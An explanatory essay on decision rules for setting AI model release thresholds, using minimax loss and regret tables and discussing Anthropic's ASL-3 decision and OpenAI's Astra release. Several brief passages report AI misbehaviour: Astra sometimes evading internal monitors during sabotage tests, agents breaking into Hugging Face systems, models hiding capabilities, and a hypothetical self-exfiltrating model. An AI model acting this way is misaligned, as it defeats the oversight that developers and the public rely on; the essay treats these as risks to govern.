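Sunstein's own test is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the decision-maker loses by avoiding it. Answering these questions requires a rough idea of the size of each outcome, but no probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator might well reject the ban if a $10 million loss is not very serious.

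In the running table, his test gives the strict threshold little support. Choosing it over the middle one reduces the loss by 20 if the hazard is high, but increases it by 30 if the hazard is low and by 25 if it is moderate. The comparison changes if a highly hazardous release does 10,000 units of damage instead of 100. The middle threshold, which releases a third of such models, then produces a loss of about 3,360 in the high-hazard scenario, and avoiding that is well worth an extra loss of 30. The best reply to the complaint that minimax loss disregards every scenario but the worst is that, when the worst loss is large enough, the differences in the other scenarios are small by comparison.

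The reply works less well when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard and have nothing left for the likely but less severe ones. A regulator responsible for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks from AI could face a similar problem.

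### Which scenarios count

Removing one column from the table can change the choice. Without the high-hazard column, the largest losses are 20, 15 and 40, so the middle threshold becomes the minimax choice. A committee that uses minimax loss must therefore decide whether high hazard is possible at all, and a member who is 99 per cent sure that it isn't has no way to express that degree of confidence.

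Adding a scenario can also change the choice. Suppose attackers already have a comparable model from another source and defenders urgently need this one. If the losses in that scenario are 10, 50 and 90, from the loosest threshold to the strictest, the strict threshold's largest loss rises to 90, and the criterion selects the middle threshold, whose largest loss is 60. Sunstein warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own, which is a realistic possibility in cybersecurity.

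Gardiner's answer is to consider only credible threats. Sunstein notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. Still, people can often agree that a threat is credible when they can't agree on its probability. Their judgement may also become outdated. Sunstein says that Gardiner and Elster's examples, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Minimizing expected loss also requires choosing scenarios, but adding an unlikely one usually changes the average only slightly.

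### When no test can exclude the worst

The earlier gate of 16 passes out of 20 released 5 per cent of hazardous models and held back 4 per cent of acceptable ones. With the table's figures, its loss is about 2 under low hazard and 43 under high hazard. The strict threshold has a loss of 40 in both scenarios, so it is still the minimax choice. Choosing it adds 38 units of loss under low hazard and avoids 3 under high hazard. Even if the gate let through only one hazardous model in a thousand, its largest loss would be 40.06, and the strict threshold would remain the minimax choice.

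This result depends on a hold causing the same loss in every column. If holding back a harmless model caused a loss of 50 and holding back a hazardous one still caused a loss of 40, the strict threshold's largest loss would be 50, and the gate would have the smallest maximum loss, at 43. So minimax loss can favor good tests, but only when a false hold causes a larger loss than a justified one. Minimax regret distinguishes the two kinds of hold more directly by counting only the avoidable part of each loss.

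The decision also depends on when the developer applies the rule. A developer who applies it again after seeing a perfect score will find that high hazard is still possible, and will hold the model. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an example by Seidenfeld in which someone who reapplies minimax after each observation would pay a small sum to avoid learning something relevant. The paper defends choosing the whole plan before any data come in, as developers do when they set a release threshold. That removes the incentive to avoid information, but a developer who plans ahead may still choose a plan that ignores the tests.

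A defender of minimax loss can accept that the rule sometimes forbids every release, and argue that if nobody can exclude a catastrophe, the developer should build better tests or safeguards before asking for permission. This is reasonable when the scenario is specific enough to work on. A vague fear that a model might do something terrible gives the developer nothing to fix, so the hold could last forever.

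### Limits, margins and the burden of proof

In practice, regulators and developers use milder rules. One is a fixed limit on risk, like those in aviation and nuclear power. A decision-maker can exclude every option that exceeds the limit and choose the remaining one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the limit is a loss of 60 in any scenario, which excludes the permissive threshold. If the probability of high hazard is 0.05, the middle threshold is then the best choice, with an expected loss of 13.25 compared with 40 for the strict one. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people chose a similar rule for distributing income. They preferred the highest average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A limit can also apply to each month, with a deadline for better evidence.

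Another milder rule uses what the decision-maker knows about the probabilities. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes planners who can give only lower and upper probabilities and who guard against the worst average within that range. If the probability of high hazard is between 0.05 and 0.30 and moderate hazard stays at 0.15, the worst averages are 33, 25.75 and 40, so the middle threshold is best. If the range extends to 0.60, they become 63, 40.75 and 40, and the strict threshold is slightly better than the middle one. The choice depends on the upper end of the range, so a developer with evidence that lowers it may be able to justify a release.

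A safety margin applies the same caution to capability. The developer acts as if the model were near the top of the range the evidence allows, even when the best estimate is lower. A "cannot rule out" rule goes further by shifting the burden of proof, so that uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold triggers the same protections as proof that it has.

### Two "cannot rule out" decisions

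The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 included such a rule. Anthropic had to apply stricter protections to a model if it crossed a capability threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

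Claude Opus 4 reached this uncertain zone in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stricter standard, ASL-3, but could not rule out that it did. The company applied the standard as a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further evaluation showed they were unnecessary. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

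The decision had a modest effect on access. Anthropic released the model with classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of harmful answers. At first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. If the precaution was unnecessary, it used some extra computation and wrongly blocked some questions. This is close to the situation in which Rawls and Gardiner recommend maximin.

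OpenAI's precautions in August 2026, while it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, were more burdensome. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reports a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. Uncertainty about Astra explains only part of this burden, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

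When OpenAI settled on the Critical level on 1 September, it also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and said it would release the model soon. It released the model two days later. The general public got a version that refuses more cyber requests, while a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, so the restriction also lost it business. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

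Under minimax loss, both companies would have withheld their models if the only alternative had been an unprotected release, but they also had the option of releasing with safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards add a loss of 5 units in every scenario and cut the harm from a highly hazardous model from 100 to 30. The largest loss is then 35, which makes this option better than the strict threshold under minimax loss. But if the decision-maker includes a scenario in which the model is highly hazardous and the safeguards fail completely, the largest loss is 105 and the strict threshold is again better.

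Safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. Classifiers form a second barrier, so an attacker would succeed less than the remaining 8.5 per cent of the time. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI knew Astra was Critical but released it because it judged the safeguards good enough.

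### The confidence behind the frameworks

Collman and colleagues argue that company frameworks place far too much confidence in judgements of this kind. They reviewed five, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and in their reading the companies treat test results as facts about what a model can do. An evaluation can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because users may later find better prompts or tools and the model may hide what it can do. The frameworks didn't properly account for tests that miss a dangerous capability, and they mostly covered routes to harm that people had already identified.

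Collman and colleagues contrast this with older industries, citing NASA, which often publishes both its estimate of the probability of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. None of the five frameworks included a limit on the risk that may remain after all safeguards are in place, or a process for estimating that risk. They add that if Google DeepMind uses "cannot rule out" to mean a particular level of confidence rather than zero chance, it could easily say so.

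Some of the criticism is out of date. OpenAI has replaced the framework the critics reviewed and now monitors models during training, which they had faulted companies for neglecting. But its September announcements about Astra include many test results and no estimate of the remaining probability of severe harm.

Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits, a rule closer to expected loss than to minimax loss. They also believe that continued frontier research will very likely end in disaster. Many developers reject that view, but the complaint about missing numbers doesn't depend on it. They think even a guess, such as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by some unforeseen route, would be far more informative than saying nothing.

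Such a number would matter in the illustration with safeguards. If a developer treats the model as highly hazardous, releasing it loses 35 when the safeguards work and 105 when they fail, while holding it loses 40. Release has the lower average loss only if the safeguards fail less than about 7 per cent of the time.

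## Setting the threshold by minimax regret

In the running table, minimax loss selects the strict threshold, which loses 40 units even when the hazard is low and the developer could have lost nothing. A developer who finds that loss excessive but has no probabilities to work with can compare thresholds by how much of each threshold's loss was avoidable. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret as a criterion for doing this in 1951.

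In symbols, the regret of threshold *t* in scenario *s* is

*R*(*t*, *s*) = *L*(*t*, *s*) − min *L*(·, *s*).

The developer finds each threshold's largest regret across all scenarios and adopts the threshold whose largest regret is smallest. The running table gives the following regrets.

| Threshold | Low hazard | Moderate hazard | High hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
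| Middle | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict | 40 | 25 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret selects the middle threshold. Whichever scenario is true, that threshold loses at most 20 more than the best of the three.

### Staying close to the best choice

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes maximin and minimax regret as two ways to look for a choice that works uniformly well over everything that might be true. Minimax regret judges an action by how far it falls short of what was achievable. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) calls a choice "uniformly near-optimal across all states" if this shortfall is always small. The guarantee also applies to averages, so whatever the true probabilities are, the middle threshold's expected loss is at most 20 above that of the best threshold. A difference of 20 may or may not count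 as small in a table where losses go up to 100.

Regret also puts false releases and false holds on one scale. Manski shows that when a choice depends on test data, the regret in a given state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss that the wrong choice adds. In the middle row, for example, a one-in-four chance of a false hold that adds 40 gives the regret of 10, and a one-in-three chance of a false release that adds 60 gives the regret of 20. Manski contrasts this with conventional hypothesis testing, which caps the probability of one error in advance, regardless of the size of the losses. A rule that at most 5 per cent of hazardous models may pass has the same defect, because the limit is the same whether a false release does a million dollars of damage or a billion.

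Another argument comes from infrastructure planning. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, report that Britain's National Grid used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly choice of network projects. They point out that minimax loss can let one bad scenario determine the choice, even if the decision has little effect in that scenario. Suppose that when this model's hazard is low, a competitor's model does 100 units of damage regardless of what the developer does. The losses in the low-hazard column become 100, 110 and 140, and minimax loss switches from the strict threshold to the permissive one. The regrets stay the same because the extra 100 is added to every loss in the column.

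Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax loss and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimax regret's advantage is small, and costs drawn this way don't resemble those of a catastrophe.

Good tests also do better under minimax regret than under minimax loss. The gate that requires 16 passes out of 20 has regrets of about 2 under low hazard and 3 under high hazard, so minimax regret ranks it well above the strict threshold. With the same figures, minimax loss ranked the strict threshold higher no matter how accurate the tests were.

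TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions after the fact. A regulator is in a similar position, but blame is a poor guide to regret in the technical sense. False holds leave so little evidence that a regulator who mainly fears blame will lean towards the strict threshold, whereas minimax regret also counts the loss from false holds.

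### A few scenarios decide the result

The middle threshold does well partly because the worst loss in the table is modest. If each highly hazardous model does *H* units of damage when released, the middle threshold's regret under high hazard is (*H* − 40)/3. Once *H* exceeds 160, this regret is greater than the strict threshold's maximum of 40, and minimax regret selects the strict threshold. At the 10,000 units considered earlier, the middle threshold's regret is 3,320, and a gate would beat the strict threshold only if it released fewer than about 0.4 per cent of highly hazardous models. For a large enough catastrophe, minimax regret is about as cautious as minimax loss unless the tests are extremely good.

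The result also depends on which scenarios the committee lists. Without the high-hazard column, the largest regrets are 5, 10 and 40, and the criterion selects the permissive threshold. Removing the same column moved minimax loss only to the middle threshold. Removing the moderate-hazard column changes nothing.

Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if a decision consists of *n* numbers that can vary continuously, and the cost or regret functions are suitably well behaved, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. A cut-off on a continuous score is a single number, so two scenarios could determine it even if the committee had drawn up fifty. Planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Anderson and Zachary suggest using any partial knowledge available, for instance by requiring that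 an extreme scenario be less likely than the core scenario it departs from.

### When the probabilities lie in a range

Suppose moderate hazard has a probability of 0.15 and high hazard has a probability between 0.01 and 0.20. One way to extend regret to this case is to treat each probability in the range as a possible state of the world and compare the thresholds' expected losses in each state, much as Manski compares the mean outcomes of medical treatments. A threshold's regret at a given probability is then its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any threshold at that probability.

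At 0.01, the permissive threshold has an expected loss of 4 and the middle one 11.25, so the middle threshold has a regret of 7.25. At 0.20, the middle threshold has the lower expected loss, and the permissive threshold has a regret of 2.25. These are each threshold's largest regrets in the range, so the developer chooses the permissive one. If the range extends to 0.40, the permissive threshold's largest regret rises to 12.25 and the developer chooses the middle one. The choice changes when the upper end of the range passes 0.30.

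| Range for high hazard | Permissive | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.20 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 36 |
| 0.01 to 0.40 | 12.25 | 7.25 | 36 |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | 23 | 5.25 | 32 |

For the range in the last row, minimizing the worst average loss narrowly selected the strict threshold. By regret, the middle threshold is clearly best, because its average loss is never more than 5.25 above that of the best threshold for the true probability.

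Another extension, minimax expected regret, averages the entries of the regret table instead. It compares the developer with someone who knows the true scenario, whereas the first version uses someone who knows only the right probabilities. For the range from 0.01 to 0.20, the largest expected regrets are 12.75 for the permissive threshold and 10.5 for the middle one. This version therefore favors the middle threshold, unlike the first. Both figures occur at 0.20, so the lower end of the range doesn't affect the choice between the two in this example. The first version seems fairer for a release decision, because better evidence can narrow the range of probabilities but no test will reveal the true scenario for certain.

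*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives each probability a weight for how plausible it is and multiplies the expected regret under that probability by the weight. If the developer considers only 0.01 and 0.20 and gives 0.20 half the weight of 0.01, the largest weighted regrets are about 6.4 for the permissive threshold and 8.6 for the middle one, so the developer again chooses the permissive threshold. The weights let a developer discount the far end of a range without excluding it, but setting them requires some of the judgement that the range was supposed to avoid.

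### Staged release as a fraction

A developer can also release a finished model to some users and withhold it from others. Suppose that, compared with withholding the model, full release gains *g* if the model is acceptable and loses *l* if it is too hazardous. Suppose also that gains and losses are proportional to the share of users, *z*, who get the model. If the model is acceptable, the developer forgoes (1 − *z*)*g*. If it is too hazardous, the regret is *zl*. Raising *z* shrinks the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

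*z* = *g* / (*g* + *l*).

With *g* = 10 and *l* = 90, the developer releases the model to 10 per cent of users, and the regret is 9 in both cases. If staging were impossible, the developer would do best to withhold the model, which has a maximum regret of 10.

This is a special case of a formula that Manski derives for a health planner who can give a new treatment to part of a population. He argues for diversifying because treating everyone alike avoids one kind of error but risks the other at full size, while splitting the population makes both errors but limits the size of each. A developer using minimax loss would not split users here, because releasing to even a few makes the worst case worse. Diversifying can also improve on the middle threshold in the running table. If the developer applies that threshold but makes a fifth of the users wait whatever the results, the regrets become 16,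 5 and 16, under the same assumption of proportionality.

The share is 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* = *l*/*g* is the loss ratio. This is also the highest probability of elevated risk at which the odds rule would release the model to everyone. At a loss ratio of 20 the share is just under 5 per cent, and at 100 it is about 1 per cent.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the minimax regret, in the notation used here, as *gl*/(*g* + *l*) when the decision-maker can diversify and the smaller of *g* and *l* otherwise. When *l* is larger than *g*, staging therefore reduces this regret by a proportion equal to the share released. The reduction is a tenth at a loss ratio of 9 and about 1 per cent at a ratio of 100. Diversification alone is therefore a weak argument for staging where people fear a catastrophe. What the developer can learn from the first users may be a much better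 argument.

Proportionality is also a doubtful assumption. Manski's medical example assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else's health. But a cyberattack or a pathogen affects people other than the user, and a single capable attacker among the first tenth of users might do all the damage. If even the smallest release exposes the public to the full loss of 90, every positive share has a largest regret of 90, and the developer should withhold the model.

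However, a developer can choose which users get access first. If vetting reduces the expected harm per user to a fifth of the average, the two regrets are equal where 10(1 − *z*) = 18*z*. This raises the share to about 36 per cent, provided that enough such users exist and none of them passes the access on. Such selection may conflict with laws or norms of equal treatment, which Manski notes often prevent a planner from treating similar people differently.

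Even if one user could do all the damage, a developer could have an expected regret of 9 in both cases by holding a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of releasing the model to everyone. Hardly anyone would accept such a lottery, which suggests that people don't judge decisions of this kind by average regret alone.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is menu dependence, which means that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others is selected. Suppose the decision-maker could also withhold the model and fund defences that help only if the hazard is high. The losses of this option, again invented for illustration, are 70, 70 and 5. The best achievable loss under high hazard falls from 40 to 5, so the regret of each original option under high hazard rises by 35.

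| Option | Low hazard | Moderate hazard | High hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Middle | 10 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Strict | 40 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Withhold and defend | 70 | 55 | 0 | 70 |

Minimax regret now selects the strict threshold instead of the middle one, although the losses of both are unchanged and the decision-maker rejects the new option. Adding a rejected option could not change the choice under expected loss or minimax loss. In pairwise comparisons, the middle threshold has a smaller maximum regret than each of the other three options. The strict threshold loses to the middle one and also to withholding and defending, yet it wins when all four are available. Anderson and Zachary construct an example in which the pairwise preferences among three options form a cycle.

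Menu dependence lets interested parties influence the choice by adding options. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best one in some scenario, adding another option with suitable gains and losses can make it the minimax regret choice. This applies to all three thresholds, since each is the sole best in one column. For example, a developer who wants the permissive threshold could propose an aggressive launch plan that gains 60 if the hazard is low and loses 100 otherwise. The largest regrets are then 60 for the permissive threshold, 70 for the middle one, 100 for the strict one and 85 for the plan itself, so the committee rejects the plan and adopts the permissive threshold.

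Even when probabilities are limited to a range, removing one option can change how minimax regret ranks the others. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player thinks the probability that her opponent makes a certain move is between 0.25 and 1. Three of her four actions tie for the lowest maximum regret, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, the other two no longer tie.

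### The axioms and the replies

In the same year as Savage's proposal, John Milnor began comparing such criteria by the conditions they satisfy. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) treats the decision-maker as a player facing an indifferent opponent. Three of the conditions theorists use in these comparisons show what each criterion gives up. First, adding the same amount to every loss in a scenario should not change the ranking of the options, as in the example of the competitor's model. Second, adding a new option should not reorder the old ones. Third, listing the same scenario twice should not change the ranking. The table compares the two minimax criteria with a rule that averages the losses, giving every listed scenario equal weight.

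| Criterion | Ignores a loss common to all options in a scenario | Keeps its order when an option is added | Ignores duplicate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |

Equal weights select the middle threshold in the running table. If someone splits the high-hazard column into three with identical losses, for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, equal weights select the strict threshold instead. Expected loss with considered probabilities meets all three conditions, because the decision-maker can divide the probability of high hazard among the new columns. But this method requires the decision-maker to have those probabilities.

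Anderson and Zachary prove that this menu dependence extends beyond minimax regret. Suppose a rule ranks options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls when a regret rises, and changing one option never reorders two others. With three or more options, any such rule is equivalent to minimizing expected loss under some set of probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of this independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the chooser can't express as one set of probabilities. On this view, menu dependence comes from using regret without probabilities, and a different formula of the same kind won't avoid it.

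Stoye's axioms, as Anderson and Zachary summarize them, keep two weaker forms of independence. Under both, a new option can't change the choice unless it is itself chosen. The first applies only when no option's outcome depends on the scenario. The second applies more widely, if there is no scenario in which the new option is strictly better than all the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) retains the second axiom in a version of minimax regret for decisions with data.

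The second axiom limits manipulation. *Maximin Safety* (2015) observes that the axiom protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which a plainly inferior option alters people's choice between better ones. The paper's own criterion lacks this protection because it measures each option against the worst one available. On the running table, that criterion selects the middle threshold, but it switches to the strict one if someone adds a pointless option with losses of 200, 200 and 100. To influence the choice under minimax regret, an interested party must offer an option that would be best in some scenario, or persuade the committee that it would be, and the committee can check such claims. For example, the option of withholding and defending changes the choice only if its loss under high hazard is below 20, so a sceptic can ask for evidence that the defences would work that well.

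A bolder reply is that the new option should matter because it shows that most of the loss under high hazard is avoidable, so a choice that leaves that loss in place should look worse than before. This has some force, but it doesn't explain the switch to the strict threshold, which also leaves 35 units of avoidable loss. Under high hazard, the strict threshold is 20 units better than the middle one with or without the new option.

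A regulator can reduce the problem by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates a regret, and by admitting only options that the decision-maker has the power to adopt. A developer can't readily pay for national cyber defences, whereas a government can, so the two may reach different thresholds from the same estimates of loss. Anderson and Zachary propose measuring each loss against the median option in a scenario instead of the best. This selects the middle threshold in the running table, and still does when either the defence option or the aggressive launch plan is added. However, a rival who adds several options at once can still shift the median, and a choice that stays close to the median may be far from the best.

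### A test on frontier compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret directly to frontier AI, but to the division of compute rather than to release thresholds. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed. A regulator must fix the three shares before it knows how safety research works. It wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, but it must limit the services that customers lose and may delay no capability by more than 12 months.

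Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies: a baseline, nine that change one feature and three that combine changes. In some, safety work is much less productive, or its results carry over only partly to stronger models. For each technology, Gan finds the shares that an informed regulator would choose from a grid of constant allocations. Regret is the increase in the probability of catastrophe over that choice under the fixed rule. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret among those that respect both limits in all 13 cases.

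In the ten technologies where safety work does not also advance capability, the fixed rule raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the informed choice. Across 12 variants of the model's parameters, this regret is at most 1.13 points. Where safety work does advance capability, it is 7.2 to 10.7 points across the same variants. All these figures depend on an assumed hazard. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, for example, is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. The bounds also apply only to rules on the grid, and a regulator who could choose freely might do better than the informed benchmark.

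The comparison still helps to show which kind of ignorance contributes most to regret. In one baseline case, the fixed rule gives 14.5 per cent of compute to safety and has a maximum regret of 5.90 points. Learning whether spillover exists would cut this to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. Low productivity makes every allocation worse but barely changes their ranking. Spillover reduces the delay and lost services that safety work causes, so a regulator who knew it existed could set a larger safety share than an uninformed one could safely promise. Much of the regret therefore comes from comparing the fixed rule with allocations that the regulator was not free to commit to beforehand, and a critic of menu dependence could fairly object to that.

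A rule with small regret can also leave a very high risk of catastrophe. The same fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at 58 per cent in the baseline technology. If danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the probability is above 99 per cent, yet the regret is zero because no allocation on the grid that meets the regulator's limits does better. Gan notes that measuring regret in percentage points shrinks the differences between rules when catastrophe is nearly certain, and that measuring it in units of hazard could rank the rules differently.

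## Looking for a threshold that is acceptable across scenarios

A decision-maker who worries that even a threshold with small regret may lead to unacceptable losses can set a ceiling on loss, then choose the threshold that keeps losses under that ceiling in the widest range of scenarios. This criterion is called satisficing robustness. Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing* in the 1950s to describe people who settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The decision-maker may also find that no threshold is good enough.

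If the probability of moderate hazard is again held at 0.15 and the probability of high hazard is *h*, the expected losses are 3 + 100*h* (permissive), 10.75 + 50*h* (middle) and 40 (strict). The next table gives the highest *h* at which each threshold's expected loss stays within a given ceiling. The ceilings, like the losses, are illustrative.

| Ceiling | Permissive | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
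| 15 | 0.12 | 0.085 | Never within the ceiling |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.185 | Never within the ceiling |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.385 | Never within the ceiling |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.585 | Always within the ceiling |

The middle threshold is slightly more robust than the permissive one when the ceiling is 20, but less robust when it is 15. The permissive threshold starts from a lower loss, but as *h* grows, its loss rises twice as fast. Both thresholds have an expected loss of 18.5 when *h* is 0.155, so the permissive one is more robust only when the ceiling is below 18.5.

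### How wrong an estimate can be

Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel developed *info-gap theory* for decisions in which people have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it is. An info-gap is the difference between what decision-makers know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. The analyst needs a model that links each option to an outcome, a requirement for that outcome, and a description of how reality might depart from the estimate. This description consists of sets of possibilities around the estimate, which widen as the *horizon of uncertainty* grows. The horizon has no upper limit, so the analyst never has to name a worst case. An option's robustness is the largest horizon at which its outcome meets the requirement for every possibility in the set.

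Suppose the developer's best estimate of *h* is 0.05. The robustness of threshold *t* at ceiling *C* is the largest number *a* for which

expected loss of *t* ≤ *C* for every *h* between 0.05 − *a* and 0.05 + *a*,

leaving out values of *h* that are impossible. At a ceiling of 20, the permissive threshold has a robustness of 0.12 and the middle one 0.135. At a ceiling of 15, the figures are 0.07 and 0.035.

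At a ceiling of 8, the permissive threshold has zero robustness, because its expected loss is already 8 when the estimate is exactly right. Ben-Haim argues that predicted outcomes in general have no robustness to errors in the knowledge used to predict them. A developer who promises the predicted loss therefore leaves no room for error, and must accept a higher ceiling to gain some.

Ben-Haim also defines *opportuneness*, the smallest error in the estimate that could lead to a better result than expected. If a loss of 5 would count as a windfall, the permissive threshold would achieve it if *h* were 0.02, an error of only 0.03. The middle threshold could never achieve it, because its expected loss is at least 10.75. A regulator who mainly fears catastrophe probably won't care much about this, but a developer might.

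### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making for problems with many uncertain quantities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. Analysts using it start from the options and look for the assumptions under which each one fails, whereas they would usually try to agree on the probabilities before comparing options.

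The people involved in the decision first set out their goals, the options they want to compare and the quantities they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to simulate every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They search the results for the conditions that separate an option's failures from its successes, often with algorithms that reduce thousands of failures to a short description. Finally, they revise the options to address those failures and run the model again. A revised option often includes a first step, warning signs to watch for and a planned response to each sign.

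An early application compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. The researchers used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 plausible futures. Combining taxes and subsidies was robust whether they looked for low regret over many futures or at the largest regret.

A small version for release thresholds could vary *h* over 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the damage from releasing a highly hazardous model over 50, 100, 200 and 400 units, which gives 20 futures. The middle threshold still releases a third of the highly hazardous models, and everything else in the running table stays the same. The next table shows at how many of the four damage levels each option's expected loss is at most 20.

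| Probability of high hazard | Permissive | Middle | Middle with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 futures | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The strict threshold fails in all 20 futures. The middle one fails in eight, and *h* is at least 0.20 in seven of these. Most of the excess loss in these futures comes from hazardous models that pass the tests, so the analyst looks for a way to limit the damage after release. The last column shows the results with monitoring, assuming that it always adds 2 units of loss but lets the developer withdraw a highly hazardous model after a quarter of the damage is done. This option passes in 15 futures. It still fails whenever *h* is 0.40, so the analyst would then look for a remedy for that case or tell the regulator that no option covers it.

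Analysts often use regret to measure performance in Robust Decision Making. They may look for the option that keeps regret below a set level over the widest range of futures, so that one extreme future doesn't determine the choice, as it can under minimax regret. Suppose regret in the original three-threshold problem must not exceed 5, measured against the lowest expected loss at each value of *h*. The permissive threshold meets this ceiling for *h* from 0 to 0.255, the middle one from 0.055 to 0.685, and the strict one from 0.485 up to the maximum of 0.85. The middle threshold has the widest range. The strict threshold never met a ceiling of 20 on loss, but it now has a wider range than the permissive one because every threshold has a large loss when high hazard is likely, and regret counts only the excess over the lowest loss.

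A regret ceiling also reintroduces menu dependence, since a new option can lower the best achievable loss and so raise an existing threshold's regret above the ceiling. With a ceiling on loss itself, a new option cannot change the range over which the others are acceptable.

### A proposal for frontier AI policy

Planners use Robust Decision Making widely for climate and disaster risks, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers should use it in their safety policies. In Mengesha's view, policies based on forecasts tend to fail either because the parties can't agree on the assumptions and so do nothing, or because they follow a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Stress-testing a policy across hundreds of futures would shift attention from predicting what will happen to finding actions that work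 in many circumstances.

Mengesha grants that current frameworks have clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but objects that each developer's triggers cover only its own models and treat each hazard separately. They include no plan for what to do if, for example, a model copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself further, or a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

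The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans listing their triggers for action, their intended responses and the resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

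Mengesha supports the case for shared plans with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players stopped contributing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they were uncertain where the danger point was. The analogy is plausible because developers also disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. But the experiments are about whether people will contribute to a common effort, so they don't show which release threshold a developer should adopt.

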